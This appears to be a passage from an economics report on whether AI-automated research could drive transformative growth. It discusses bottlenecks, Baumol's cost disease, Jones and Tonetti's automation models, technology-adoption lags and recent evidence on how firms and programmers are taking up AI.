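HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic itself considers lines of code almost certain to overstate its engineers' productivity gain. The engineers reported a fourfold gain, half the eightfold increase in lines of code, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high.

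Bottlenecks would produce a gap like this. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code, and Claude now writes it all. She can spend twice as long on everything else, so her output at most doubles if the tasks cannot substitute for each other, or quadruples at $\sigma = 0.5$, no matter how much code Claude produces. The extra code may also be longer than necessary, which would explain part of the gap without any bottleneck.

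### Can AI do the thinking yet?

Deciding what to investigate involves much more than writing code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this broader work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

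The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their work. Those reviews covered many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

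Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But in a second test on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these and how much comes from steadily improving a score, which agents already do well.

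These failures do not count against the growth models, which assume that research-only AI can do the whole job. But they suggest that in mid-2026 judgement was one of the bottlenecks, alongside laboratories and computers. It may be one of the easier ones to remove, because if AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers can use their verdicts to train AI to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not check whether the reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

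### Can AI turn anyone into a technician?

If AI did the thinking, more people would have to do lab work, and AI might help train them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of this idea, but it tested models that are now more than a year old.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals, such as keeping a cell culture alive, but no instructions. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

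AI made no detectable difference to the trial's main outcome, finishing a sequence of three difficult tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

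AI was least useful when participants needed exact technical details. It often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

AI made a much bigger difference on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of problems correctly without AI and more than 17% with it. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that AI helps more with knowing what to do than with doing it.

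A research-only AI could direct experienced technicians instead of undergraduates with eight weeks of practice. The technicians already have the manual skills and would only need to be told which experiment to run next. The trial is more relevant to how fast the supply of technicians could grow, and 1.4 times as many successful beginners would fall far short of matching an artificial workforce that doubles every year.

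## Can slow sectors hold back the whole economy?

A research-only AI would improve some industries more than others. It might make solar panels and medicines far cheaper while doing little for nursing or primary schools, where people would still do the work. The growth equations in the earlier sections leave out this difference because they treat the economy as if it made a single product, so each advance in technology raises all output by the same percentage.

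### Baumol's argument

The American economist William Baumol described the problem in 1967. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now makes many times as much in an hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

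Whether this slows growth depends on what people buy. Suppose 50 people make radios, 50 cut hair, and customers always want the two in the same proportion. If the radio factories become ten times as productive, about 41 workers have to move from radios to haircuts to keep that proportion, leaving nine making radios and 91 cutting hair. Output of each rises by 82%. Even if the factories became infinitely productive, output of each would only double, because all 100 people would be cutting hair.

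Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Nobody in the example is poorer, and everyone gets more haircuts than before. But once nearly all workers are in the slow sector, average productivity can grow only as fast as that sector's productivity.

### Nordhaus's test on American industries

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus tested the argument on American industry data for 1948 to 2001. Prices in technologically stagnant industries clearly rose relative to other prices, as Baumol had predicted. The real output of those industries fell relative to the rest, so Americans bought relatively less of what had become more expensive. Outside manufacturing, employment and hours tended to grow more slowly in industries with fast technical progress.

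These results alone don't show that slow industries reduce overall growth. If people cut back enough on an expensive service, its share of spending falls, and so does its effect on overall growth. Slow industries drag growth down only if their share rises, which happens when the elasticity of substitution is below one. Nordhaus called this drag the "growth disease" and, according to Hartwig, found it in the United States. Hartwig later applied the same test to Switzerland.

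How much slow sectors hold back growth depends on how far their productivity has fallen behind that of faster sectors, not on how long the gap took to develop. If AI did a century of research in a decade, the economy would also go through a century's worth of cost disease in that decade.

### A worked example

The following is arithmetic and not a forecast. Two sectors each start with half of all spending, and the elasticity of substitution between their products is 0.5. Research raises productivity in the fast sector by 30% a year, compounded continuously, and does nothing for the slow one. Labour is the only input, and workers can change sectors freely. The fast sector's share of spending after $t$ years is then

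$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-0.5)\times 0.3\,t}}$$

and total output grows at $0.3 \times s$.

| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of total output | Output relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32% | 9.6% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.4% | 3.6 |
| Long run | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |

In the first ten years, the price of the fast sector's products relative to the slow sector's falls to a twentieth of what it was. People respond by buying about four and a half times as much of them, relative to the slow sector's products. Because the relative price falls by a larger factor than purchases rise, the fast sector's share of total spending keeps shrinking. Research in the fast sector is going as well in year 20 as in year 1, but by then it adds little to the growth of the whole economy.

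The outcome depends heavily on the size of the slow sector. If the slow sector starts with 10% of spending instead of half, output can rise 100-fold before it levels off, and it rises almost 50-fold in the first 20 years. Baumol's argument therefore counts against transformative growth only if research would leave a large part of the economy behind, not just a few trades.

### What would infinite software be worth?

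The idea of weak links draws heavily on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford, calculated the gain from unlimited productivity at a fixed set of tasks. The formula is the same as for research when nobody can change jobs, $(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, except that $s$ is now the tasks' share of GDP.

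Software is about 2% of the American economy. With $\sigma = 0.5$, infinitely good software would therefore make the country about 2% richer, according to Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the formula to all cognitive work, which it puts at a third of GDP, and gets a gain of 18% with $\sigma = 0.3$. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the managing editor of the journal that printed the published essay, reports a similar result from that essay. AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which is what the formula gives if $\sigma$ is 0.2.

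These gains are so small partly because, in the formula, everyone who used to do cognitive work becomes idle. If they could all retrain and do the remaining tasks as well as anyone else, the 18% gain would become 78%, which is still far from transformative growth.

Jones and Tonetti have better evidence for weak links in what businesses pay for computers. Computers' share of income in the American private sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. A falling share is what an elasticity below one predicts. (The rise in the 1990s shows that it need not fall every decade. Computing was getting cheaper then too, but firms were finding new uses for it even faster.)

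Jones also warns in the essay that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks sooner. Improving a chain requires strengthening nearly every link, but an attack on just one, such as the financial system, can do a great deal of damage.

### Why has growth not stopped already?

Baumol's argument implies that 150 years of uneven progress across sectors should have slowed American growth much more than it has. Aghion and colleagues suggest that automation keeps offsetting this drag by moving tasks out of the group where productivity grows slowly.

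In their model, GDP combines many goods with an elasticity of substitution below one. People make each good until somebody automates it, and capital makes it from then on. If $\beta$ is the automated fraction of goods, then

$$\frac{\text{capital's share of income}}{\text{labour's share of income}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

Automating more goods raises capital's share of income. But as machines accumulate, the goods they make become cheaper, which lowers capital's share through the Baumol effect.

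Automation and the drag from slow sectors can balance, producing steady growth. If machines take over a constant fraction $\theta$ of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows in the long run at $\theta/(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, even if no other technology improves. With $\sigma = 0.5$, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces 2% growth. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, labour still earns about two-thirds of all income when machines do almost all tasks, because the few left to people are essential and expensive. They admit that they have no strong reason to expect automation to keep the pace this balance requires, since economists don't know enough about how inventors choose what to automate.

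### Automating goods, ideas or both

If machines take over all production, output depends only on capital. The economy can then turn output into more machines without running short of workers, and growth keeps rising as long as the machines keep improving.

Aghion and colleagues find that even when AI automates the production of ideas, explosive growth can be prevented by Baumol's effect, in which slow-improving parts of the economy hold back the rest. In an appendix, they add that AI could slow or even end growth if some steps of innovation still need people, because it could make it easier for firms to take business from each other and so discourage investment in new ideas. Their model allows explosive growth when the production of both goods and ideas is fully automated.

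In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating all research was enough for explosive growth, even with people doing all the production. That result depends on an output equation in which technology multiplies everything, including the work of hairdressers. If research improves only the machines, and people's own tasks remain essential, those tasks eventually limit output, however fast research goes. Much of the disagreement about research-only AI is about what research improves, which is easy to miss because both sides write technology as a single letter.

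### Measuring a century of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to find out how much automation contributed to past growth. They divided production into tasks that people or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Official statistics provide output, capital, labour, and the shares of income that go to capital and labour, but not the fraction of tasks that machines have taken over.

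Jones and Tonetti searched the literature with OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that finds sources and writes reports, instead of hiring research assistants. For each sector, ChatGPT listed at least 100 tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could do in principle. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

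From this, Jones and Tonetti work out how fast people and machines have improved. The productivity of labour, in the sense their model requires, grew by 2.3% a year. But automation also concentrated the same workers on fewer and fewer tasks, which by itself would have raised labour's productivity by $1.7/(1-0.3) \approx 2.4\%$ a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for everything else, including people getting better at the tasks they kept. Machines must therefore account for nearly all TFP growth, and they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did:

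$$\underbrace{1.2\%}_{\text{TFP growth}} \approx \underbrace{-0.1\%}_{\text{people and other}} + \underbrace{0.35}_{\text{capital's share}} \times \underbrace{3.6\%}_{\text{machines' lead}}$$

They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

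This repeats the worked example with historical data. It is also the paper's closest approximation of a research-only world, since it shows what research achieves when it improves existing machines without extending them to new work. But it assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if they had fewer uses, and research-only AI could still invent ordinary machines for tasks that people now do.

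### Why growth accelerates so slowly

To look at the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. They use returns to research of one-third, close to the 0.32 used earlier.

The model has no case in which only research is automated. Research uses the same output as everything else, so automating production automates research to the same degree. The model's results also don't provide a limit on the effects of research-only AI, because production would be less automated than in the model and research far more automated.

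In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is still below 3% a year in the early 2070s if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Their January draft put output per person 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March draft, the most recent full version found for this report, lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, and Jones's slides from May appear to raise it to 15%. Growth is this slow because each turn of the loop depends on tasks that people still do. Two versions of the simulation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, although growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the one where people keep 3% of tasks for ever, and explodes in the one where machines eventually take over every task.

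Small revisions have changed the long-run result completely. In the January draft, the feedback was strong enough for explosive growth. In the March draft, its strength is 0.95, just below the threshold of one. With a population growing at 1% a year, long-run growth is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1\%}{1-0.95} = 19\%$$

although the economy takes a very long time to get there. At 0.90 the same formula gives 9%, and at 0.97 it gives 32%. Nobody can measure the strength of the feedback that precisely.

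Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These dates are not forecasts, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice what the United States has had.

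Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030, so that the remaining weak links will be things like energy instead of human labour. If the robots arrive on time, this is a good answer to Jones and Tonetti, but it relies on AI doing production work, which research-only AI does not do.

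### How much rests on ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti warned in the January draft that its numbers were very preliminary and likely to change. They called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. They still label the March draft preliminary and describe the measurement as "heroic". They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

They checked what happens if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate. Machines' lead over people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and people and "other" sources could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, so the historical finding could disappear. Asking ChatGPT the same question repeatedly would reveal random errors, but not a tendency to call a task automated when people still do half of it.

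Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the prediction of 4% by 2040 to show how much economists and the heads of AI companies disagree. He is right that weak links explain most of the gap, but the figure is a poor summary of what economists know. It comes from a superseded draft, depends on a chatbot's estimates, and applies to AI that automates at the historical pace.

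### Do people substitute more easily over decades?

A household cannot replace its childminder with cheap electronics this year, but over 30 years people can change where they live, how they learn and what they do for fun. The next table repeats the two-sector example with other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Highest possible output, relative to start |
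|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10.6% | 6.9% | 32 |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 24.5% | 28.6% | No limit |

The long-run elasticity would have to be at least one to remove the ceiling, but 0.8 would be almost enough to allow decades of very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower. But these estimates concern how firms produce things, so they are weak evidence about what families would buy after a generation of falling prices.

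The declining shares of farming and manufacturing in GDP suggest that products are poor substitutes for one another. But people also spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, even when prices stay the same, which would shrink farming's share however easily products substitute for one another. This would still hold back growth, because spending would still move to the slow sectors.

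### Products that don't exist yet

The example and Jones and Tonetti's model both assume a fixed list of things to produce. Jones and Tonetti defend this by treating an invention as a new way to do an old task. For example, a farmer with a satellite-guided tractor is still tilling the soil. They also note that when tasks are complements, adding a new essential task can lower output, because the new task could be another weak link. They tried a version with new products, found that it made many of the same predictions, and left it for future research.

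New products can keep growth up if they are made in the fast sector and draw spending away from the slow one. In the worked example, the fast sector's share begins to fall by 3.75 percentage points a year. To keep it at half, new products would have to attract an extra 3.75% of all spending every year. Each year's shift would be larger than the entire share of income that now goes to computers in American business, which is 3.0%. This looks very demanding, although nobody has seen what inventors could do with a thousand times as much research.

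Medicine offers more hope, because it can make a slow task unnecessary. The polio vaccine emptied the iron lung wards by preventing the disease, without making hospital staff any faster at looking after patients. Jones and Tonetti give helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night as an example of work that people will probably keep doing for decades. A drug that prevented dementia would remove that weak link without automating any care. For such advances to stop slow sectors from holding back the whole economy, a large share of slow work would have to exist only because of problems that research can solve, which is plausible for nursing homes but much less so for kindergartens.

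### Slow sectors that speed up

Baumol's argument depends on a sector that research cannot improve, but industries that economists consider stagnant do not always stay that way. Retailing was once a standard example of a service that could hardly improve. Yet according to Jones and Tonetti's figures, total factor productivity in American retailing grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing.

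Even modest progress in the slow sector changes the example a lot. If research raises productivity there by 5% a year instead of zero, total growth is still 10.6% after ten years and 6.9% after 20, and it then settles at the slow sector's own rate of 5%. So growth of 20% a year can continue indefinitely only if productivity in the slow sector also rises by 20% a year.

Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If research could only train and equip people to do the same tasks slightly better, they would improve at close to that minimum rate. For much faster improvement, research would have to produce ordinary machines that take over the tasks, and people would have to install them.

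### Gains that GDP leaves out

The slowdown in the example depends on which prices are used to measure output. After 20 years, the fast sector makes 38 times as much as at the start, and the slow sector nearly twice as much. At the first year's prices, total output has risen 20-fold. The 3.6-fold rise in the table uses prices that change as the economy does, which is closer to how American statisticians now calculate real GDP. It is also the better guide to how much people gain in this example, because the 38th television is worth much less to a family than the first.

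Longer life is a more serious omission from GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than anything AI does for economic growth. Jones's slides value a life at $10 million, a typical figure in American policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If new medicines halved that rate, the benefit would be worth about $45,000 per person every year, roughly half of GDP per person, but almost none of it would show up in GDP.

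The estimate is crude because economists get such values from what people, mostly of working age, will pay to avoid small risks, while most deaths occur among the old. It also doesn't show that automated research would transform *growth*, which is a claim about output. To call the result transformative, we would have to accept enormous improvements in people's lives as enough, even if measured growth stayed ordinary. Longer lives could even make the cost disease worse, because people who survive to 95 in poor health need a great deal of care. To avoid this, the extra years would have to be mostly healthy.

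## Does human adoption delay growth or cap it?

Slow sectors would hold growth back even if every firm used the best methods available, and most firms don't. A better battery raises output only after a carmaker has redesigned its cars around it, retrained its mechanics and found buyers. If only research and development were automated, people would still have to do this work.

This requires two measures of technology. From here on, $A$ is the technology that research has made available, and $P$ is technology in practice, the average level that firms use. Laboratories raise $A$, but output depends on $P$. Economists have described the link between them in two ways that predict almost the same growth in ordinary times. If research accelerates, one implies that growth follows a few years later, and the other that growth cannot rise above a ceiling.

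### Closing the gap

Educated American farmers tended to take up new methods early because they could follow the technical journals and judge which ideas were promising. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until their friends had tried a method and done well. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, built a model on this observation. In the notation used here (they wrote $A$ for technology in practice), it is

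$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \Phi\,(A-P)$$

Firms close a fraction $\Phi$ of the gap each year, and $\Phi$ rises with education. For example, $\Phi = 5\%$ could mean that each year 5% of firms rebuild with the best existing technology and the others change nothing.

Suppose that $A$ grows at a steady rate $g$. If $P$ grows more slowly, the gap widens, so firms have more to adopt and $P$ speeds up. This continues until $P$ also grows at $g$, which means that $gP = \Phi(A-P)$, or

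$$\frac{P}{A} = \frac{\Phi}{\Phi+g}$$

With $\Phi$ at 5% and the frontier growing at 1.2% a year, technology in practice settles at 81% of the frontier, about 18 years behind it. If AI then raises the frontier's growth to 50% a year, technology in practice falls to one eleventh of the frontier. At that rate the frontier rises elevenfold in less than five years, so firms would be, on average, less than five years behind it, and their technology would also be improving by 50% a year.

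The delay is short even if people adopt new technology very slowly. The growth rate of technology in practice passes 30% in the fifth year after the frontier speeds up if $\Phi = 5\%$, and about two years later if $\Phi = 1\%$.

This mild result assumes that people can improve their methods much faster than they do now. When the frontier is 11 times the level of current practice, closing 5% of the gap in a year means improving current practice by 50%. People now improve their methods by about 1% a year, but the equation assumes they can reach 50% as soon as there is enough to adopt.

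### A limit on how fast people can change

Suppose instead that managers and workers can absorb an improvement of at most 5% a year over their current practice. $P$ then grows at 5% a year, however fast research advances. With the extra capital that follows, output per person would grow at about 8% a year ($5\%/0.6$), four times today's rate but well short of transformative growth. For output to grow by 30% a year, people would have to absorb an improvement of about 17% a year.

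Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared Nelson and Phelps's equation with a *logistic* one that has this kind of cap. Leaving out a country's own inventions, the logistic equation is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = c\,P\left(1-\frac{P}{A}\right)$$

The bracket can never exceed one, so $P$ can never grow faster than $c$. Benhabib and Spiegel explain the difference by suggesting that technologies far ahead of those already in use may be hard to adopt. For example, a tractor with satellite guidance is of little use to a farmer who ploughs with oxen and has nowhere to get it repaired.

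The table compares the two equations when the frontier's growth jumps from 1.2% to 50% a year, with $\Phi$ and $c$ both at 5%. All growth rates compound continuously.

| Years after the jump | Frontier, relative to start | Growth in practice, gap-closing | Level in practice, gap-closing | Growth in practice, capped | Level in practice, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2% | 1.00 | 1.2% | 1.00 |
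| 2 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.11 | 3.5% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 12 | 32% | 2.06 | 4.6% | 1.19 |
| 10 | 148 | 48% | 17.3 | 5.0% | 1.52 |

Ordinary growth in a rich country cannot show which equation is right. When the frontier is 24% above current practice, the gap-closing equation gives growth of 1.2% a year and the capped one gives 1.0%, a difference too small to detect in the data. When the frontier is 11 times current practice, the gap-closing equation gives 50% a year and the capped one 4.5%. Useful evidence therefore has to come from people who were far behind the frontier, and it has to show whether they changed faster because they had more to adopt.

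Whether human adoption delays growth or caps it also depends on whether firms can skip steps. If a firm can rebuild only once every ten years but can go straight to the best design each time, growth is only delayed. Many families skipped a step in this way when they got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. If staff have to master today's process before they can run the next one, the firm can't skip steps, and growth is capped.

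Office computers followed the delay pattern for decades. Chip density doubled about every two years, and offices kept up by replacing old machines. By the formula, an office that replaces a fifth of its computers each year would have an average machine at 36% of the frontier, about three years behind. But an office can switch to faster computers without reorganising its work, and most of the evidence for slow adoption concerns changes that require reorganisation.

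### Countries that were far behind

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two equations on TFP growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the frontier. The capped version fit the data better. In their preferred estimate, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, while most of the countries above it caught up somewhat.

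This is the best direct evidence for a cap, but its setting is quite different from automated R&D. American productivity reflects technology already in use, so the test cannot show how quickly American firms would adopt new technology from American laboratories. Countries with very little schooling in 1960 also had other problems, such as civil wars and bad governments, that could have slowed their growth. The cap also rises with education, and by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold. But the threshold depends on how fast the frontier grows too, and growth of 50% a year could leave every country below it.

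The East Asian tigers are a harder test, because they were far behind and very good at catching up. Income per person in Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995. Much of that growth came from building up capital. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) cites two sets of estimates for TFP growth, and the more favourable set ranges from 1.5% a year in Korea to 3.7% in Taiwan.

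If technology in practice in these countries was a third of the American level, the gap-closing equation with $\Phi = 5\%$ would predict growth of 10% a year, far more than any of them achieved. The capped equation with $c = 5\%$ would predict 3.3%, which is about right. However, the gap-closing equation also fits Taiwan if $\Phi$ is a little under 2%, and with that value a frontier growing at 50% a year would be only about seven years ahead of practice. The most successful catch-ups on record therefore rule out fast gap-closing but are consistent with both slow gap-closing and a cap.

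### Lags measured in years

Comin and Hobijn instead estimated how many years each of 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. They inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, which rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. For example, the first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and they estimate that the United States adopted powered merchant shipping in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

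The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. It had been shrinking for two centuries, by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the average lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

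Some of this fall must be an illusion, because a technology invented after 2000 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years, and countries that still haven't adopted it are missing from the average. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before 1950 as after it, and most of those older technologies had enough time for long lags to appear in the data.

A technology's arrival in a country is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, with some signs of convergence for the newest technologies. Intensity matters at least as much as arrival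 for growth, because one modern factory does little to raise a country's average income.

If the lag were a fixed number of years, adoption would delay growth but not cap it. At the recent average lag, a surge in research would take 15 years to show up in output. Nelson and Phelps thought a fixed lag unreasonable, because firms adopt new techniques faster when those techniques are more profitable. A firm that falls another year behind gives up about 1% of its potential productivity if the frontier is growing at 1.2% a year, and 39% if it is growing at 50%.

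### Electric motors and reorganised factories

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains why factories were slow to adopt electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900. Their share passed 50% around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach. The first firms to electrify often swapped the engine for a big motor and kept everything else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order the work was done, usually in a new single-storey building. Owners were reluctant to scrap old factories that still ran well.

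TFP growth in American manufacturing was then about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors. So an entire sector reorganised deeply while its productivity grew about 5% a year for ten years. This fits a delay better than a low cap, but it was a single wave of change after a 40-year wait. With automated research, the next wave would arrive before firms had finished adapting to the current one.

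Reorganisation also costs money, and official statistics largely miss what that money buys. When a firm pays its staff to redesign how they work, their wages count as a cost, but the better organisation they build doesn't count as output. Measured productivity therefore stagnates or dips while firms invest in reorganising, and rises later, when the investment raises output. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes this pattern, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the *productivity J-curve*. In 2021, the three estimated that correcting for such investment around computers and software would raise American TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

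Because of the J-curve, disappointing early statistics are a poor test of any new technology. The J-curve supports the view that human adoption delays growth rather than capping it if firms can reorganise faster by spending more. It supports a cap if there are too few experienced managers to carry out the reorganisation, however much firms pay.

Management does seem to be scarce. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged five months of free consulting for large textile firms in India (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). The consultants introduced practices that had been standard elsewhere for decades, such as regular maintenance, records of defects and orderly stockrooms, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The firms made this gain once, with outside help. For the economy to grow by 30% a year, the average firm would need a gain of that size every year, from methods nobody had tried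 before.

### Leaders that pull away

Firms within rich countries provide another test, since some are far behind others. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry worldwide with the rest. From 2001 to 2013, labour productivity in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year at the leading firms and about 0.6% a year at the others.

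This evidence seems to count against the gap-closing equation, in which laggards should speed up as leaders pull away. It may overstate the problem, because productivity measured from revenue also rises when a dominant firm charges higher prices. Still, it isn't clear that slow firms have been quick to copy fast ones.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy organisation, cites Fort and colleagues' finding that a drag common to all firms, not a shortage of ideas, has slowed growth. EIG suspects that methods now spread more slowly from the best firms to others. It also names slower growth in the labour supply and large companies that use political influence to keep out rivals. It argues that many more new ideas from AI would not solve any of these problems.

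The argument is plausible, but its central step is a guess. Fort and colleagues did not investigate what the common drag was, and EIG offers only possible explanations. One study EIG cites suggests that slower growth in the labour supply is the main cause of the falling rate of new businesses. If it is also the main cause of the drag, the drag has little to do with technology adoption.

### How quickly people are adopting AI

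AI itself is the most closely watched new technology today, and individuals have taken it up fast. By late 2024, according to Fruits and Stout, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used AI tools, a faster start than personal computers or the internet made. In February 2026, METR reported that its latest experiment on programmers could no longer give a reliable estimate of AI's effect, mainly because more of them declined to take part if it meant working without AI. (Its experiment a year earlier had found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower, so enthusiasm for a tool is not proof that it helps.)

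Firms have moved more slowly. When the US Census Bureau began asking in September 2023, 3.7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau has since broadened the question, and under the new wording the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that pace, six percentage points a year, more than half of firms would be using AI within about five years. However, this measure counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business.

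Wide use of AI for coding has not raised output much so far. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 programmers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6%. Presumably people would have written most of that code without AI.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the extra work from writing code to releasing it to customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each adopter of an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately, although some of the difference could come from other changes during the year.

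Developers who used every generation of AI coding tools, including agents that work alone, saved 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects, and finished 30% more releases. Before a release, other people have to review the changes and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, half the median that Jones and Ahmadpoor found between people on research teams. With an elasticity that low, extra code is almost useless unless people review more of it.

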